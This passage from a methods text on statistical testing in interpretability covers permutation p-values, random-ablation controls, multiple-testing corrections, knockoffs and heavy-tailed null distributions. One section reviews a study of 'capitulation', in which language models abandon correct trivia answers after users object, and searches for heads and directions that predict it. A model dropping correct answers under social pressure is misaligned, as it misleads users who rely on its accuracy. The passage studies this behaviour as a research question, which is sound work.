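Suppose a set has no effect. To end up with a p-value below 0.048, it has to get a small p-value from the 250 draws, and the first round doesn't make that more likely. To end up with a p-value of exactly 0.048 or slightly above, it has to beat all 20 of the first draws, which has a probability of 1/21. So the chance of a false discovery stays within its limit at every threshold, whether or not the 250 draws include the first 20. The researcher must report the new p-value even if it is worse, and the correction must still cover all 12 settings, as it did in this study.

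It is not legitimate to add more draws only when the first result is disappointing. Suppose a researcher makes 19 draws, stops if p is at most 0.05, and otherwise continues to 99 draws and tests again. Each test alone has a false-positive rate of 5%, but the chance that at least one of them gives a false positive is 6.6%. Testing more times along the way raises it further. Running both rounds and reporting the smaller p-value has the same effect.

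### When one random control is enough

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* compares each ablation of selected heads with the ablation of a single random set from the same layers. It argues that one random set is enough when ablating it has a small, one-sided effect, and recommends at least five sets when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

The study tests this in an appendix on three models with about a billion active parameters. Each model must copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its score is its accuracy after the ablation. The study repeats the random control with eight new seeds for each model.

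| Model | Accuracy without ablation | Original control | Mean of eight re-runs | Range of re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |

In OLMo, the original control was typical, and any of the nine random draws would have led to the same conclusion. In Pythia, it was the highest of the nine. The rule still worked in this case, because a random ablation that raises accuracy from 4% to 36% is obviously strange and prompted the re-runs.

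A single draw gives no information about the spread, so the rule would have failed if the first control in Pythia had come out near 4%. The effect would have looked small, one control would have been adequate under the rule, and nobody would have learned that other random sets gave results from 0.65% to 36%.

The study also does not always follow its own rule. In its main experiment on OLMoE, ablating four selected heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to zero, and ablating the single random set reduced it to 1.30%. The random set therefore had 73% of the effect of the selected one, which is not a small effect. The study attributes this to similar heads in the same layers. The eight re-runs used a looser selection of heads, so they do not show whether this random set was typical.

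The best argument for using a single random control per model is that the results can be combined across models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* trained a small model from six different seeds, and in each one the selected heads mattered far more than a random set. If the selected heads were no different from random ones, the probability of their mattering more in all six models would be (1/2)⁶, or 0.016. This supports the selection method in general, but not the particular heads selected in any one model.

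Relying on a single random set is much riskier for steering. Given the range that Kadir and Sonntag found, one random set could have made any of their 12 discovered sets look either excellent or harmful. They point out that two earlier studies of visual heads each relied on one random set.

Some of their own later comparisons also use a single random set, as they acknowledge. In a suite of pointing tasks with 880 items, a discovered set of 20 heads had a steering score of 0.139 and a random set had 0.102. The p-value for the difference was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it is based on the variation between items, so it only shows that the discovered set beats this particular random set. Another random set might well score higher than both, and testing more items would not reveal that.

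The number of random sets tested limits what a researcher can claim about random sets in general. If a selected set beats the only random set it is compared with, up to 95% of all random sets could still match or beat it, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 45% if the selected set beats all of 5 random sets, 14% if it beats all of 20, and 1.2% if it beats all of 250.

One control is therefore enough when good evidence already shows that random sets vary little compared with the effect, as in the masking test on Qwen3-VL-8B. Without such evidence, five to ten controls give a rough idea of the spread. A corrected p-value requires enough controls to satisfy the inequality.

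### A study with enough draws

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) planned for the correction. Jiang trained small models to track a quantity along a sequence, such as how deeply brackets are nested, and used a probe to find the direction in a layer's activations that best revealed it. Jiang then removed that direction and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random directions.

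Jiang ran eight main tests, covering two tasks, two models and two kinds of random direction, and used 500 random directions. With a Holm correction over eight tests, at least 159 draws are needed for any result to reach significance at the 0.05 level. With 500 draws, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 8/501, or 0.016, and the test with the smallest p-value could still pass if two of the random directions did as much damage as the real one.

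Jiang reports that all adjusted p-values were at most 0.02. Elsewhere, the paper reports using 200 draws for the second kind of random direction, which had to match the real one in how much the activations vary along it. If four tests used 500 draws and four used 200, and the real direction beat every random one, the largest adjusted p-value would be 4/201, or about 0.020, which agrees with the reported figure.

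These p-values are convincing evidence that removing the probe's direction does more damage than removing a random one, but they do not show that the model needs the information the probe detected. When Jiang trained a new probe after the removal, the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, so the information was still there.

### Stopping early

Most heads in a ranking have no effect, and a few draws are usually enough to show that a head is unremarkable. Sequential Monte Carlo testing saves the remaining draws. The classic version, which the statisticians Julian Besag and Peter Clifford proposed in 1991, works like this:

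1. Choose a number h, such as 10.
2. Make random draws until h of them have reached the head's score.
3. If this happens at draw n, set p = h/n.

The p-value is at most h/n only if fewer than h of the first n − 1 draws reached the head's score. In that case, the head's score is among the top h of n scores. If the head has no effect, the scores are exchangeable and this happens with probability h/n, so the p-value is valid.

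A small change allows the researcher to stop at any time. Suppose that b of the first n draws have reached the score, with b still below h. The h-th one cannot come before draw n + h − b, so the final p-value can be at most

$$p_n = \frac{h}{n + h - b}.$$

This bound is an anytime-valid p-value, so the researcher can check it after every draw and stop as soon as it is low enough, which is not allowed with (b + 1)/(B + 1).

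Dropping heads early greatly reduces the number of draws. Suppose one of 144 heads beats every draw and the other 143 have no effect. With h = 1, a head drops out the first time a draw reaches its score. If the limit is 2,879 draws per head, a head without an effect lasts 8.5 draws on average, and the whole analysis takes about 4,100 draws, compared with 414,576 if every head gets the full number.

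With h = 1, one unlucky draw eliminates a head for good. The important head from the earlier example, which each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, would be lost 25% of the time. With h = 10, the chance of losing it falls to about 0.1%, but the head has to stay in the test for about 28,790 draws. The analysis takes about 41,500 draws in total, since heads without an effect drop out after an average of 89.

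Even with sequential testing, a head needs at least 2,879 draws to be the only one of 144 that passes. Sequential testing also saves little if every draw is used for all heads, because the draws have to continue until the last head is decided. If the decision to stop testing one head depends on the results for others, the p-values become dependent in a new way. Holm remains valid, but the usual guarantee for BH may not apply.

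In a different adaptive method, Perets and Mannor estimate each hypothesis's probability of being null, with a confidence interval, and give new draws mainly to hypotheses whose interval includes the decision threshold. In their simulations, this found more real effects than spreading the same number of draws evenly. However, when the total number of draws was small, the share of false discoveries exceeded the target of 0.15. They explain that directing the draws violates an assumption of their model in that case. An anytime-valid p-value does not have this problem.

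### Borrowing strength from the other tests

If the draws take too much compute even with early stopping, the researcher can use a pooled null, which gets more out of each draw by analysing all the heads together, but its p-values are valid only on average. The researcher can also screen the heads on separate data first, so that fewer tests need correcting.

Perets and Mannor replace the p-values with a statistical model. If a hypothesis is null, the number of draws that reach its score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to B. If it is not null, small counts are more likely. They fit a mixture of these two distributions to all the counts and use it to estimate the probability that each hypothesis is null.

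They tried this on 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares language models, to find the prompts that separate good models from bad ones. Each prompt had six comparisons in place of random draws, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/7, or about 0.14, and BH could not have selected any prompts. Their method selected 168. They checked these against the majority verdict of six other models, and 4.2% were false by that standard.

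For attention heads, such a result is unlikely. With six random draws, a head with no effect has a one in seven chance of beating them all. If 900 of 1,000 heads have no effect, about 129 of them will get a perfect count, along with at most 100 heads with real effects. More than half of the heads with a perfect count are then false discoveries, and no method can tell them from the real ones using the counts alone. The approach worked on AlpacaEval because real effects were common there; the reported figures imply that about 510 of the 805 prompts had real effects by the same standard.

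Perets and Mannor also report simulations in which BH's false discovery rate exceeded its target when there were few draws. Having few draws cannot cause this by itself, because BH applied to independent p-values of (b + 1)/(B + 1) keeps the rate at or below the target for any B.

### Knockoffs for autoencoder features

Knockoffs avoid the p-value floor because they do not use p-values. For every feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they contain no additional information about the label. The researcher then fits a model that predicts the label from the features and the knockoffs together, and computes for each feature

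$$W_j = \text{importance of feature } j - \text{importance of its knockoff}.$$

If a feature has no effect, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to win, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with very negative values is therefore an estimate of how many false ones have very positive values. The procedure selects all features with W at or above t, where t is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

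$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

One knockoff per feature is enough, however many features there are. But this method also has a minimum list length, because the numerator of its estimated false discovery proportion is at least one. Any nonempty list must contain at least 1/q features, which is 10 at q = 0.10 and 20 at q = 0.05. If only five features have real effects, the procedure will usually select nothing.

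*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applied knockoffs to 512 highly active autoencoder features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to find those related to a text's sentiment. It selected 129 of them at q = 0.10. By the formula, at most 11 features can have scored below their knockoffs by at least the threshold, because 12 would make the ratio 13/129, just above 0.10.

The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs match the distribution of the real features. The study generated them as if the features followed a joint normal distribution, but autoencoder features are far from normal, usually zero on most texts and positive on a few. If the fitted model can use that difference, a feature with no effect may score higher than its knockoff more than half the time, and the count of negative values then underestimates the number of false discoveries. A simple check is to shuffle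 the sentiment labels, rerun the procedure many times, and see how often it selects anything.

The null hypothesis is that a feature adds nothing to the prediction of sentiment once all the other features are known, so the procedure may miss both features in a pair of near duplicates. A feature may also help predict sentiment even if the language model doesn't use it. Knockoffs are random, so a second set would give a somewhat different list.

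### Cheap draws and expensive ones

The computing time per draw varies enormously between baselines. Label shuffles are fast because they reuse the heads' stored outputs, and the same shuffle can be used for every head. With a simple score, such as the difference between two averages, 10,000 shuffles for 144 heads usually take minutes on an ordinary computer, so there is no good reason to stop at 99. Refitting a probe for every shuffle is slower. At a hundredth of a second per fit, 2,879 shuffles for 144 heads take a little over an hour.

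Ablating a random set of heads means running the model again on every prompt. With 400 prompts and 50 prompts per second, one draw takes eight seconds and 999 draws take a little over two hours, which is feasible for one set. Running 2,879 separate draws for each of 144 heads would take 38 days.

Sometimes the researcher can generate random draws without running the model again for each one. Suppose the claim is that a head matters more at the point of decision than elsewhere in the text. In each text, the researcher ablates the head once at the decision point and once at another point, then stores the difference between the two effects. If the head matters equally at both points, and the points are otherwise comparable, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Randomly flipping the signs of the stored differences then gives a new draw. Twenty texts allow about a million sign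 patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is about one in a million.

When new ablations are necessary, the researcher should choose a claim that the budget allows them to test. Suppose there is time for 1,000 random sets.

| Claim | Draws per test | Floor | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 144 heads matters | 6 | 0.14 | No discoveries, whatever the data |
| Each of 12 sets of heads matters | 83 | 0.012 | Nothing with Holm; BH at 0.05 needs at least three sets |
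| Each of 4 sets of heads matters | 250 | 0.004 | Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.016 |
| One set of heads matters | 1,000 | 0.001 | p-value of 0.001 |

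## When the null distribution has heavy tails

A p-value based on counting cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), so researchers with few random draws often assume a shape for the null distribution instead. The usual shortcut is to turn the head's score s into a z-value,

$$z = \frac{s - \text{mean of the null draws}}{\text{standard deviation of the null draws}},$$

and look up how often a normal distribution exceeds it. With five draws, counting gives a p-value of at least 0.17, but a z-value of 4 gives 0.00003.

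The much smaller p-value depends on two assumptions. The null distribution has to be normal even far from its centre, where there are no draws to check it, and the draws have to give accurate estimates of its mean and standard deviation.

### Normal p-values from a heavy-tailed null

Suppose none of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small has an effect and their scores are independent. At a level of 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) accepts the top head by itself if its p-value is at most 0.05/144, or 0.00035. For a normal distribution, this corresponds to z = 3.39.

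Now suppose that the null distribution is really a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. It is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but produces extreme values much more often. A score drawn from it exceeds 3.39 with probability 0.0049, which is 14 times the intended probability. The chance that at least one of the 144 heads passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0049)^{144} \approx 0.51,$$

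so about half of all such analyses report a false discovery, instead of 5%. To bring the rate back to 5%, the threshold would have to be about 8.4 standard deviations.

A check at the usual 0.05 level would miss this problem. Without a correction, the threshold is z = 1.645, and only 3.3% of scores from this t distribution exceed it, so the shortcut looks slightly cautious in a single test. The multiplicity correction moves the threshold further into the tail, where the two distributions differ most. Extra draws don't help if the researcher uses them only to estimate the mean and standard deviation, because the assumed shape is still wrong.

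### Few draws have the same effect

Even if the null distribution is exactly normal, a mean and standard deviation estimated from a few draws are unreliable. When the draws lie close together by chance, the estimated standard deviation is too small, and an ordinary score can get a large z-value. With n draws per head, the z-value of a head with no effect follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by √(1 + 1/n). The table shows the consequences for 144 independent heads at the 3.39 threshold.

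| Draws per head | Chance that a head without an effect passes | Expected false heads | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 20 | 0.0018 | 0.27 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 7% |
| Unlimited | 0.00035 | 0.05 | 5% |

Five draws are typical when each one requires training a model from a new seed. The researcher can correct for the small number of draws by using the t distribution instead of the normal, which raises the threshold for five draws from 3.39 to about 10.4. The test is then valid if the null is normal.

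Borrowing information about the spread from other heads allows a lower threshold. Ignatiadis and Roquain describe how genomics software does this for thousands of genes with a few measurements each. The same method applies to heads if every seed gives one measurement, such as the difference between a head's score and its control. The software replaces each head's own variance with a weighted average,

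$$\tilde{\sigma}^2 = \frac{\nu_0 s_0^2 + \nu \hat{\sigma}^2}{\nu_0 + \nu}.$$

Here σ̂² is the head's own variance, ν is the number of seeds minus one, s₀² is a typical variance across all heads, and ν₀ measures how similar the heads' variances are.

A head whose five seeds average 1.2 and happen to have a variance of only 0.1 has an ordinary t-statistic of 8.5. With s₀² = 1 and ν₀ = 8, the weighted variance is 0.7, which reduces the statistic to 3.2. The threshold also falls, from about 9.5 to 4.5, because the moderated statistic has 12 degrees of freedom instead of 4. This head fails either way, but moderation gives a head with a large effect and a typical variance a much better chance of passing.

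The method assumes that measurements are normal and that variances across heads follow a particular distribution. Ignatiadis and Roquain avoid the assumption about variances by comparing the statistics with statistics computed from sign-flipped data and pooled over all units. Their guarantee still requires the units to be independent, and heads in one model rarely are.

### The capitulation study

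Assuming that the null distribution is normal can also hide real effects. Aamir and Bin Adil found an example while studying capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They tested five Qwen2.5 models and three Llama models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The models answered trivia questions from a pool of 568. After each answer, the user objected by expressing doubt, citing an authority, showing disappointment or appealing to what other people think. Each type of objection had five wordings. When the model's first answer was right, a wrong second answer counted as a flip and a right one counted as a hold.

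The researchers recorded each head's output at the last token of the prompt. For each question with at least one flip and one hold, they took the difference between the head's average output on flips and its average output on holds. They averaged these differences over questions to get a direction, then measured how well it separated flips from holds on questions not used to fit it. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random flip scores higher than a random hold, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

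For the null distribution, they shuffled the outcomes within each question 200 times. A model passed if its best head met three conditions:

- Its AUROC was at least 0.70.
- It exceeded the mean plus two standard deviations of that head's own shuffled scores.
- It exceeded the max-statistic threshold, the 95th percentile of the largest AUROC among all heads in each shuffle.

| Model | Heads | Best AUROC | Max-statistic threshold | Heads above it | Result |
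|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 336 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 | Fail |
| Qwen 1.5B | 336 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 | Fail |
| Qwen 3B | 576 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 | Pass |
| Qwen 7B | 784 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 | Fail on own threshold only |
| Qwen 14B | 1,920 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 | Fail on own threshold only |
| Llama 1B | 512 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 | Fail |
| Llama 3B | 672 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 | Fail |
| Llama 8B | 1,024 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 | Fail on own threshold only |

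Qwen 7B had the best head and the most heads above the max-statistic threshold, but it failed because its best head's AUROC of 0.840 was below its own threshold of 0.924. Only Qwen 3B passed, by a margin of 0.006. Its three passing heads were in layers 2, 29 and 35 of 36, and Aamir and Bin Adil attribute them to noise. That is plausible, because with a 5% error rate for each model, eight independent models would produce at least one false pass about a third of the time.

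Aamir and Bin Adil fixed the three conditions before collecting data, so they report this result as primary and the result without the second condition as a sensitivity analysis. They conclude from both results that the heads carry no signal beyond what they had already found in the residual stream, the running total of all layers' outputs. They advise others to drop the second condition when scanning hundreds of heads.

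### Are those null distributions really heavy-tailed?

In Qwen 7B, 150 of the 784 heads had individual thresholds above 0.821. This is surprising because the largest of 784 scores should normally be higher than a typical high score from one head. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the null distributions are heavy-tailed. However, the thresholds are weak evidence of the distributions' shape because they depend only on each head's mean and standard deviation.

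If the best head's shuffled scores averaged 0.5, a threshold of 0.924 implies a standard deviation of 0.21. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so no shuffle could score more than 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The head exceeded 0.821 in at most 10 of the 200 shuffles, because the highest score among all heads did so in at most 10. Even if all 10 had reached 1, they would account for only about 28% of the variance, so most of it must come from the other shuffles.

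A long lower tail could explain the inversion. For example, if 90% of the shuffles gave an AUROC of 0.65 and 10% gave 0.10, the mean would be 0.595 and the standard deviation 0.165. The threshold would then be 0.925, although no shuffle scored above 0.65.

Leaving out one question at a time can push the AUROC far below 0.5. Suppose that all of a head's differences between flips and holds lie along one line, and that a shuffle makes them add up to zero. When the researcher leaves out one question, the remaining differences add up to the opposite of the missing one, so the fitted direction is wrong for every question when it is left out.

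A broad, flat null distribution would have a similar effect. If the shuffled scores were spread evenly between 0.13 and 0.87, the threshold would be 0.93, which is higher than any of them. A histogram of the head's 200 shuffled scores would show which explanation is right.

The mean plus two standard deviations is a poor threshold for all these shapes, so the advice to drop it is sound. The max-statistic threshold does not assume a particular shape, but when it is set at the 95th percentile of 200 maxima, the error rate can be as high as 11/201, or about 5.5%.

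### What the heads in the capitulation study detected

Aamir and Bin Adil argue that heads in layer 0, the first layer, cannot encode whether the model is about to give in, because they have only combined information from the input tokens. Yet in Qwen 7B, 57% of the heads in layer 0 exceeded their own thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of the layers. The proportions in layer 0 were 22.5% in Qwen 14B and 21.9% in Llama 8B.

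The likely reason is the wording of the objections. Each question had one conversation for each type of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always involved different types. In Qwen 7B, expressions of doubt caused more flips than expressions of disappointment. A head that only detects the type of objection can therefore predict flips. Shuffling the outcomes breaks this link, so the head scores above its null distribution for the wrong reason, and a better estimate of the tail would not fix this.

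As a check, the researchers computed a separate direction for each type of objection. The similarities between these directions were positive in all 46 comparisons, which suggests that the main direction reflects more than the type of objection. But this doesn't show how much of an individual head's AUROC comes from the wording.

They also tested whether the models use the direction, though only for the residual stream. They removed the direction at every layer and asked the models new questions.

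| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in flip rate, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen 7B the flip rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. The direction in Qwen 1.5B had exceeded its shuffled scores, but removing it had no clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts whether the model uses what the probe detects.

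Three models are weak evidence for that conclusion. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes a fall as large as the one in Qwen 7B, so the Qwen 1.5B result is inconclusive. The researchers also used the failed direction in Qwen 1.5B as their control, rather than a random direction in Qwen 7B, so part of the fall in Qwen 7B could be a general effect of removing any direction. None of these experiments tested the 12 heads individually.

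### Unequal spreads in a pooled null

A pooled null compares each head with the null draws from all the heads, so it doesn't match any head's own null distribution if some heads have more variable null scores than others.

Suppose that 130 of the 144 heads have normal null scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 14 have a standard deviation of 4. With many draws, a score x gets a pooled p-value of

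$$p(x) = \frac{130\,\bar\Phi(x) + 14\,\bar\Phi(x/4)}{144},$$

where Φ̄ is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. A pooled p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a score of about 9.3. This is only 2.3 standard deviations for a wide head, which reaches it by chance with probability 0.010, ten times too often.

A narrow head with a score of 6 is six standard deviations above its own mean, which happens by chance about once in a billion draws. But its pooled p-value is 0.0065, because the wide heads often score that high. BH at 0.05 would select it only as part of a list of at least 19 heads.

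The total number of false discoveries can still be about right. When no head has an effect, an average of 0.05 heads pass the first BH threshold, as intended, but almost all of them are wide heads. Zhu and colleagues point out that neither pooled p-values nor the false discovery rate (FDR) protects any particular discovery, and that the two weaknesses can reinforce each other. In their example, BH at 0.05 tests four hypotheses without effects and compares the smallest p-value with 0.0125. Adding four obvious effects raises this threshold to 0.031. If four hypotheses that can never produce a small p-value are also added, the original four p-values can be halved and still meet the pooled condition, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.042.

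*Brain hemodynamic activity during viewing and re-viewing of comedy movies* describes a pooled null with this problem. The units were small blocks of brain tissue, and the null scores varied more in blocks where viewers responded alike, mainly in the visual cortex. Including those blocks would have widened the null for all the others, so the researchers took their 20 million null draws only from blocks without significant similarity between viewers. They acknowledge that this changes the null hypothesis, and say a separate null for each block would have been better but required too much computation. The narrower null makes false discoveries more likely in any excluded blocks they test.

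The usual solution is to standardise each head's scores before pooling them, as Barber and Samworth do with t-statistics. In the example, the narrow head would then stand out with a standardised score of 6, and the wide heads would lose their advantage. With very few draws per head, the standard deviations are too noisy for this to work well.

### Counting instead of assuming a shape

Rank p-values, (b + 1)/(B + 1), are valid whatever the shape of the null distribution, but they require many draws when there are many heads.

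The max-statistic correction needs far fewer. In each draw, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every head and records the highest score. The adjusted p-value of head i is

$$p_i^{\max} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \max_j s_{jb} \ge s_i\}}{B + 1},$$

where s_jb is the score of head j in draw b. Accepting every head with an adjusted p-value of at most 0.05 limits the family-wise error rate to 5%. Nineteen shuffles are enough for this to be possible, no matter how many heads there are. By contrast, with the 200 shuffles of the capitulation study and separate rank p-values, BH could not have accepted fewer than 79 of Qwen 7B's 784 heads.

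The correction also accounts for correlation between heads, because shuffling the labels preserves it. If all 144 heads always gave the same score, the maximum would behave like a single test and the threshold for a normal null would be 1.645 instead of the Bonferroni value of 3.39. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* recommends the method for radiation dose maps because neighbouring points in the body receive similar doses.

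*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) gives conditions for the guarantee. If no head has an effect, exchangeability is enough. If some heads have effects, subset pivotality is sufficient, which means the joint distribution of the scores of heads without effects is the same whether or not the other heads have effects. This condition fails if each score is a share of the total damage.

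When heads have unequal spreads, the simple maximum is valid but favours wide heads. In the example with 130 narrow and 14 wide heads, the threshold is 10.7, so the narrow head with a score of 6 fails. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) describes Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's standard remedy, which is to divide each statistic by its own standard error before taking the maximum. The threshold is then 3.39 standard deviations for every head, and the narrow head passes easily.

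Standardising works less well if the null distributions have different shapes. If a long lower tail inflates a head's standard deviation, as may have happened in Qwen 7B, standardising lowers that head's score unfairly. Another version of the Westfall–Young method replaces each score with its rank p-value and records the smallest p-value in each shuffle. This treats all shapes alike but needs many more shuffles. With 784 independent heads and only 200 shuffles, 98% of the shuffles contain at least one head at its highest value, so the smallest p-value in almost every shuffle is the lowest one possible.

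Counting baseline scores cannot recover the power lost to heavy tails. With the t distribution from the first example, a head at 6 standard deviations correctly fails the max-statistic correction, because at least one of 144 heads without effects scores that high in about 13% of rankings.

If heavy tails come from a few unusual prompts, it may help to score each component by its median effect over prompts, or by an average that leaves out the most extreme values, because these vary less than the plain average. *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* gives a related warning about comparing 20 synesthetes with 20 controls when five of the synesthetes are outliers. Because a permutation test doesn't assume normality, the researcher may never notice that the difference comes from these five people. A head's small p-value may likewise come from a handful of prompts.

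### Robust scale estimates and the empirical null

Some researchers keep the z-value but estimate the centre by the median and the spread by the median absolute deviation. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the draws from their median, multiplied here by 1.48 so that it equals the standard deviation for a normal distribution.

When the null distribution has heavy tails, using the median absolute deviation in place of the standard deviation produces more false discoveries. The median absolute deviation is insensitive to the tails, so it is only 0.65 for the t distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.39 robust units is then only 2.2 standard deviations, and an average of 2.2 of the 144 heads exceed it by chance, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary z-value.

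Robust estimates are more useful if a few null draws are contaminated. Suppose that 190 of 200 random sets of heads have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the other ten include an important head and score about 8. The threshold is 7.2 with the ordinary mean and standard deviation and about 3.7 with the robust estimates, so a selected set that scores 5 passes only the robust test. But its rank p-value is 11/201, or 0.055, because ten of the 200 random sets score higher. The robust test treats those ten sets as errors in the null distribution, so passing it does not show that the selected set is unusual among random sets.

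The empirical null, developed by the statistician Bradley Efron, uses the real scores of all the heads instead of random draws. It assumes that most heads have no effect, so the middle of the ranking consists almost entirely of null scores. The researcher fits a normal distribution to those scores and computes p-values from it. According to Barber and Samworth, Efron noted that the heads' null distributions can differ, as long as their average behaves like the fitted distribution.

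This can help when something shifts nearly all the scores or widens their spread, such as the generic effects on letter choice that Saha Roy found in hundreds of heads. The null hypothesis then becomes that a head is no different from most heads.

Like the robust z-value, the empirical null extrapolates from the centre to the tail. If the researcher fits it to the middle half of the scores, about 2.2 false heads again pass under the t distribution. With 130 narrow heads and 14 wide ones, the fitted standard deviation is about 1.09, and an average of 2.5 wide heads pass by chance. The average null distribution for this mixture is not normal, so Efron's condition does not hold.

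### Fitting the tail

Another option is to fit a curve to the highest null draws only. Extreme-value theory says that, for most distributions, the amounts by which draws exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026), in *permApprox*, describe the steps:

1. Choose a threshold u and count the k draws above it.
2. Fit the scale σ and the shape ξ of the distribution to the amounts by which those draws exceed u.
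3. For a head whose score exceeds u by y, compute

$$p = \frac{k}{B}\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

If ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−y/σ) and the tail is exponential. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavier than exponential. For example, ξ is 1/3 for the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. If ξ is negative, the scores have an upper limit, as AUROC does.

The fitted p-value can be far below 1/(B + 1). *eQTLMAPT*, which describes a genetics program, reports fitted p-values as low as 10⁻⁸ from 1,000 permutations, where counting could not go below about 10⁻³. But the largest comparison used 10,000 permutations, too few to verify a p-value of 10⁻⁸.

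The result is very sensitive to the shape. Suppose 100 of 1,000 draws exceed the threshold, σ is 0.5, and the head's score exceeds the threshold by 4. The first BH threshold for 144 heads is 0.00035.

| Fitted shape ξ | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0008 |
| 0 | 0.00003 |
| −0.1 | 0.00000001 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With 100 draws above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so all four fits are compatible with a true ξ of zero. Yet the head fails under the first fit and passes under the other three.

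The p-value in the last row is zero because the fitted distribution ends 2.5 above the threshold, below the head's score. Peschel and colleagues avoid this by requiring the fitted upper limit to exceed the observed score by a safety margin, which they tuned in simulations. This guarantees a p-value above zero, but when the requirement changes the fit, the p-value depends partly on the margin. Their simulations used two standard tests for comparing groups, so they are only indirect evidence of how the method would perform on ablation scores.

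A fitted p-value also depends on the scale of the scores. *EPEPT* describes a web service for such fits, with an option to raise each draw's excess over the threshold to a power. This keeps the draws in the same order, so the counted p-value stays the same, but it changes how heavy the tail is and therefore the fitted p-value. For attention heads, switching between probability and log-probability as the measure of damage could have a similar effect.

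Tail fitting is reasonable for extending p-values below the floor, perhaps by a factor of ten, if the fit is good. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* suggests checking the fit with the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to differences in the tails. A researcher who needs a p-value a thousand times smaller than the floor should find a way to make more draws.

### Recognising a heavy tail

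A few draws from one head are not enough to detect a heavy tail. With five draws, none can lie more than 1.79 estimated standard deviations from their mean, whatever the distribution. With 20 draws from the t distribution in the first example, there is only a 13% chance that any lies more than three true standard deviations above the mean.

Pooling the draws from all the heads is much more informative. The researcher standardises each head's draws by their own mean and standard deviation, then counts the extreme values. 144 heads with 200 draws each give 28,800 values. If the null distributions are normal, about one of these should lie more than four standard deviations above its mean. The t distribution would produce dozens. Counting the low values is also useful, because a long lower tail needs a different remedy.

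Standardising the draws first matters because unequal spreads across heads look like a heavy tail in the pooled draws. In the mixture of narrow and wide heads, each head's null is exactly normal, but about one in 400 unstandardised draws exceeds five standard deviations of the pool, compared with one in 3.5 million for a normal distribution. If the extreme values disappear after standardising, unequal spreads caused them.

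The amounts by which the top tenth of the draws exceed the rest also help. Their standard deviation is about 0.87 times their mean for a normal distribution and 1.58 times for the t distribution. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* gives an estimate of the shape based on this ratio, which in the notation above is

$$\hat{\xi} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{y}^2}{s_y^2}\right),$$

where ȳ and s_y are the mean and standard deviation of those amounts. With only 20 such draws the estimate is rough, and it tends to understate heavy tails because the largest values are usually missing from the sample.

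When the draws are random sets of heads, extreme values may also occur because some sets contain important heads. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* reports that several distributions of random sets in its Llama and Mistral models had broad tails. These could come from sets that contain important heads or from a heavy-tailed null.

To find the cause of a heavy tail, the researcher can check which heads are in the most extreme sets. With sets of five drawn from 144 heads, each head should appear in the top 20 sets an average of about 0.7 times. If one head appears in 12 of them, it is probably responsible, and removing it from those sets should bring their scores back to normal. If no head stands out, the researcher can score the same sets on different prompts. Scores that fall back towards the average came from noise in the prompts. A score that stays high suggests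 a cause in the set itself, possibly a combination of heads.

A researcher computing a rank p-value should still count the random sets that happen to contain important heads, but should also test those heads separately.

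## Checking the selected components on new data and new seeds

Heads rank at the top partly because of real effects and partly by chance, and the chance part of their scores does not carry over to new prompts. Suppose that none of 144 heads has an effect and that their scores are independent normal noise with mean zero. The top five will average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero on the prompts used to rank them, but about zero on new prompts.

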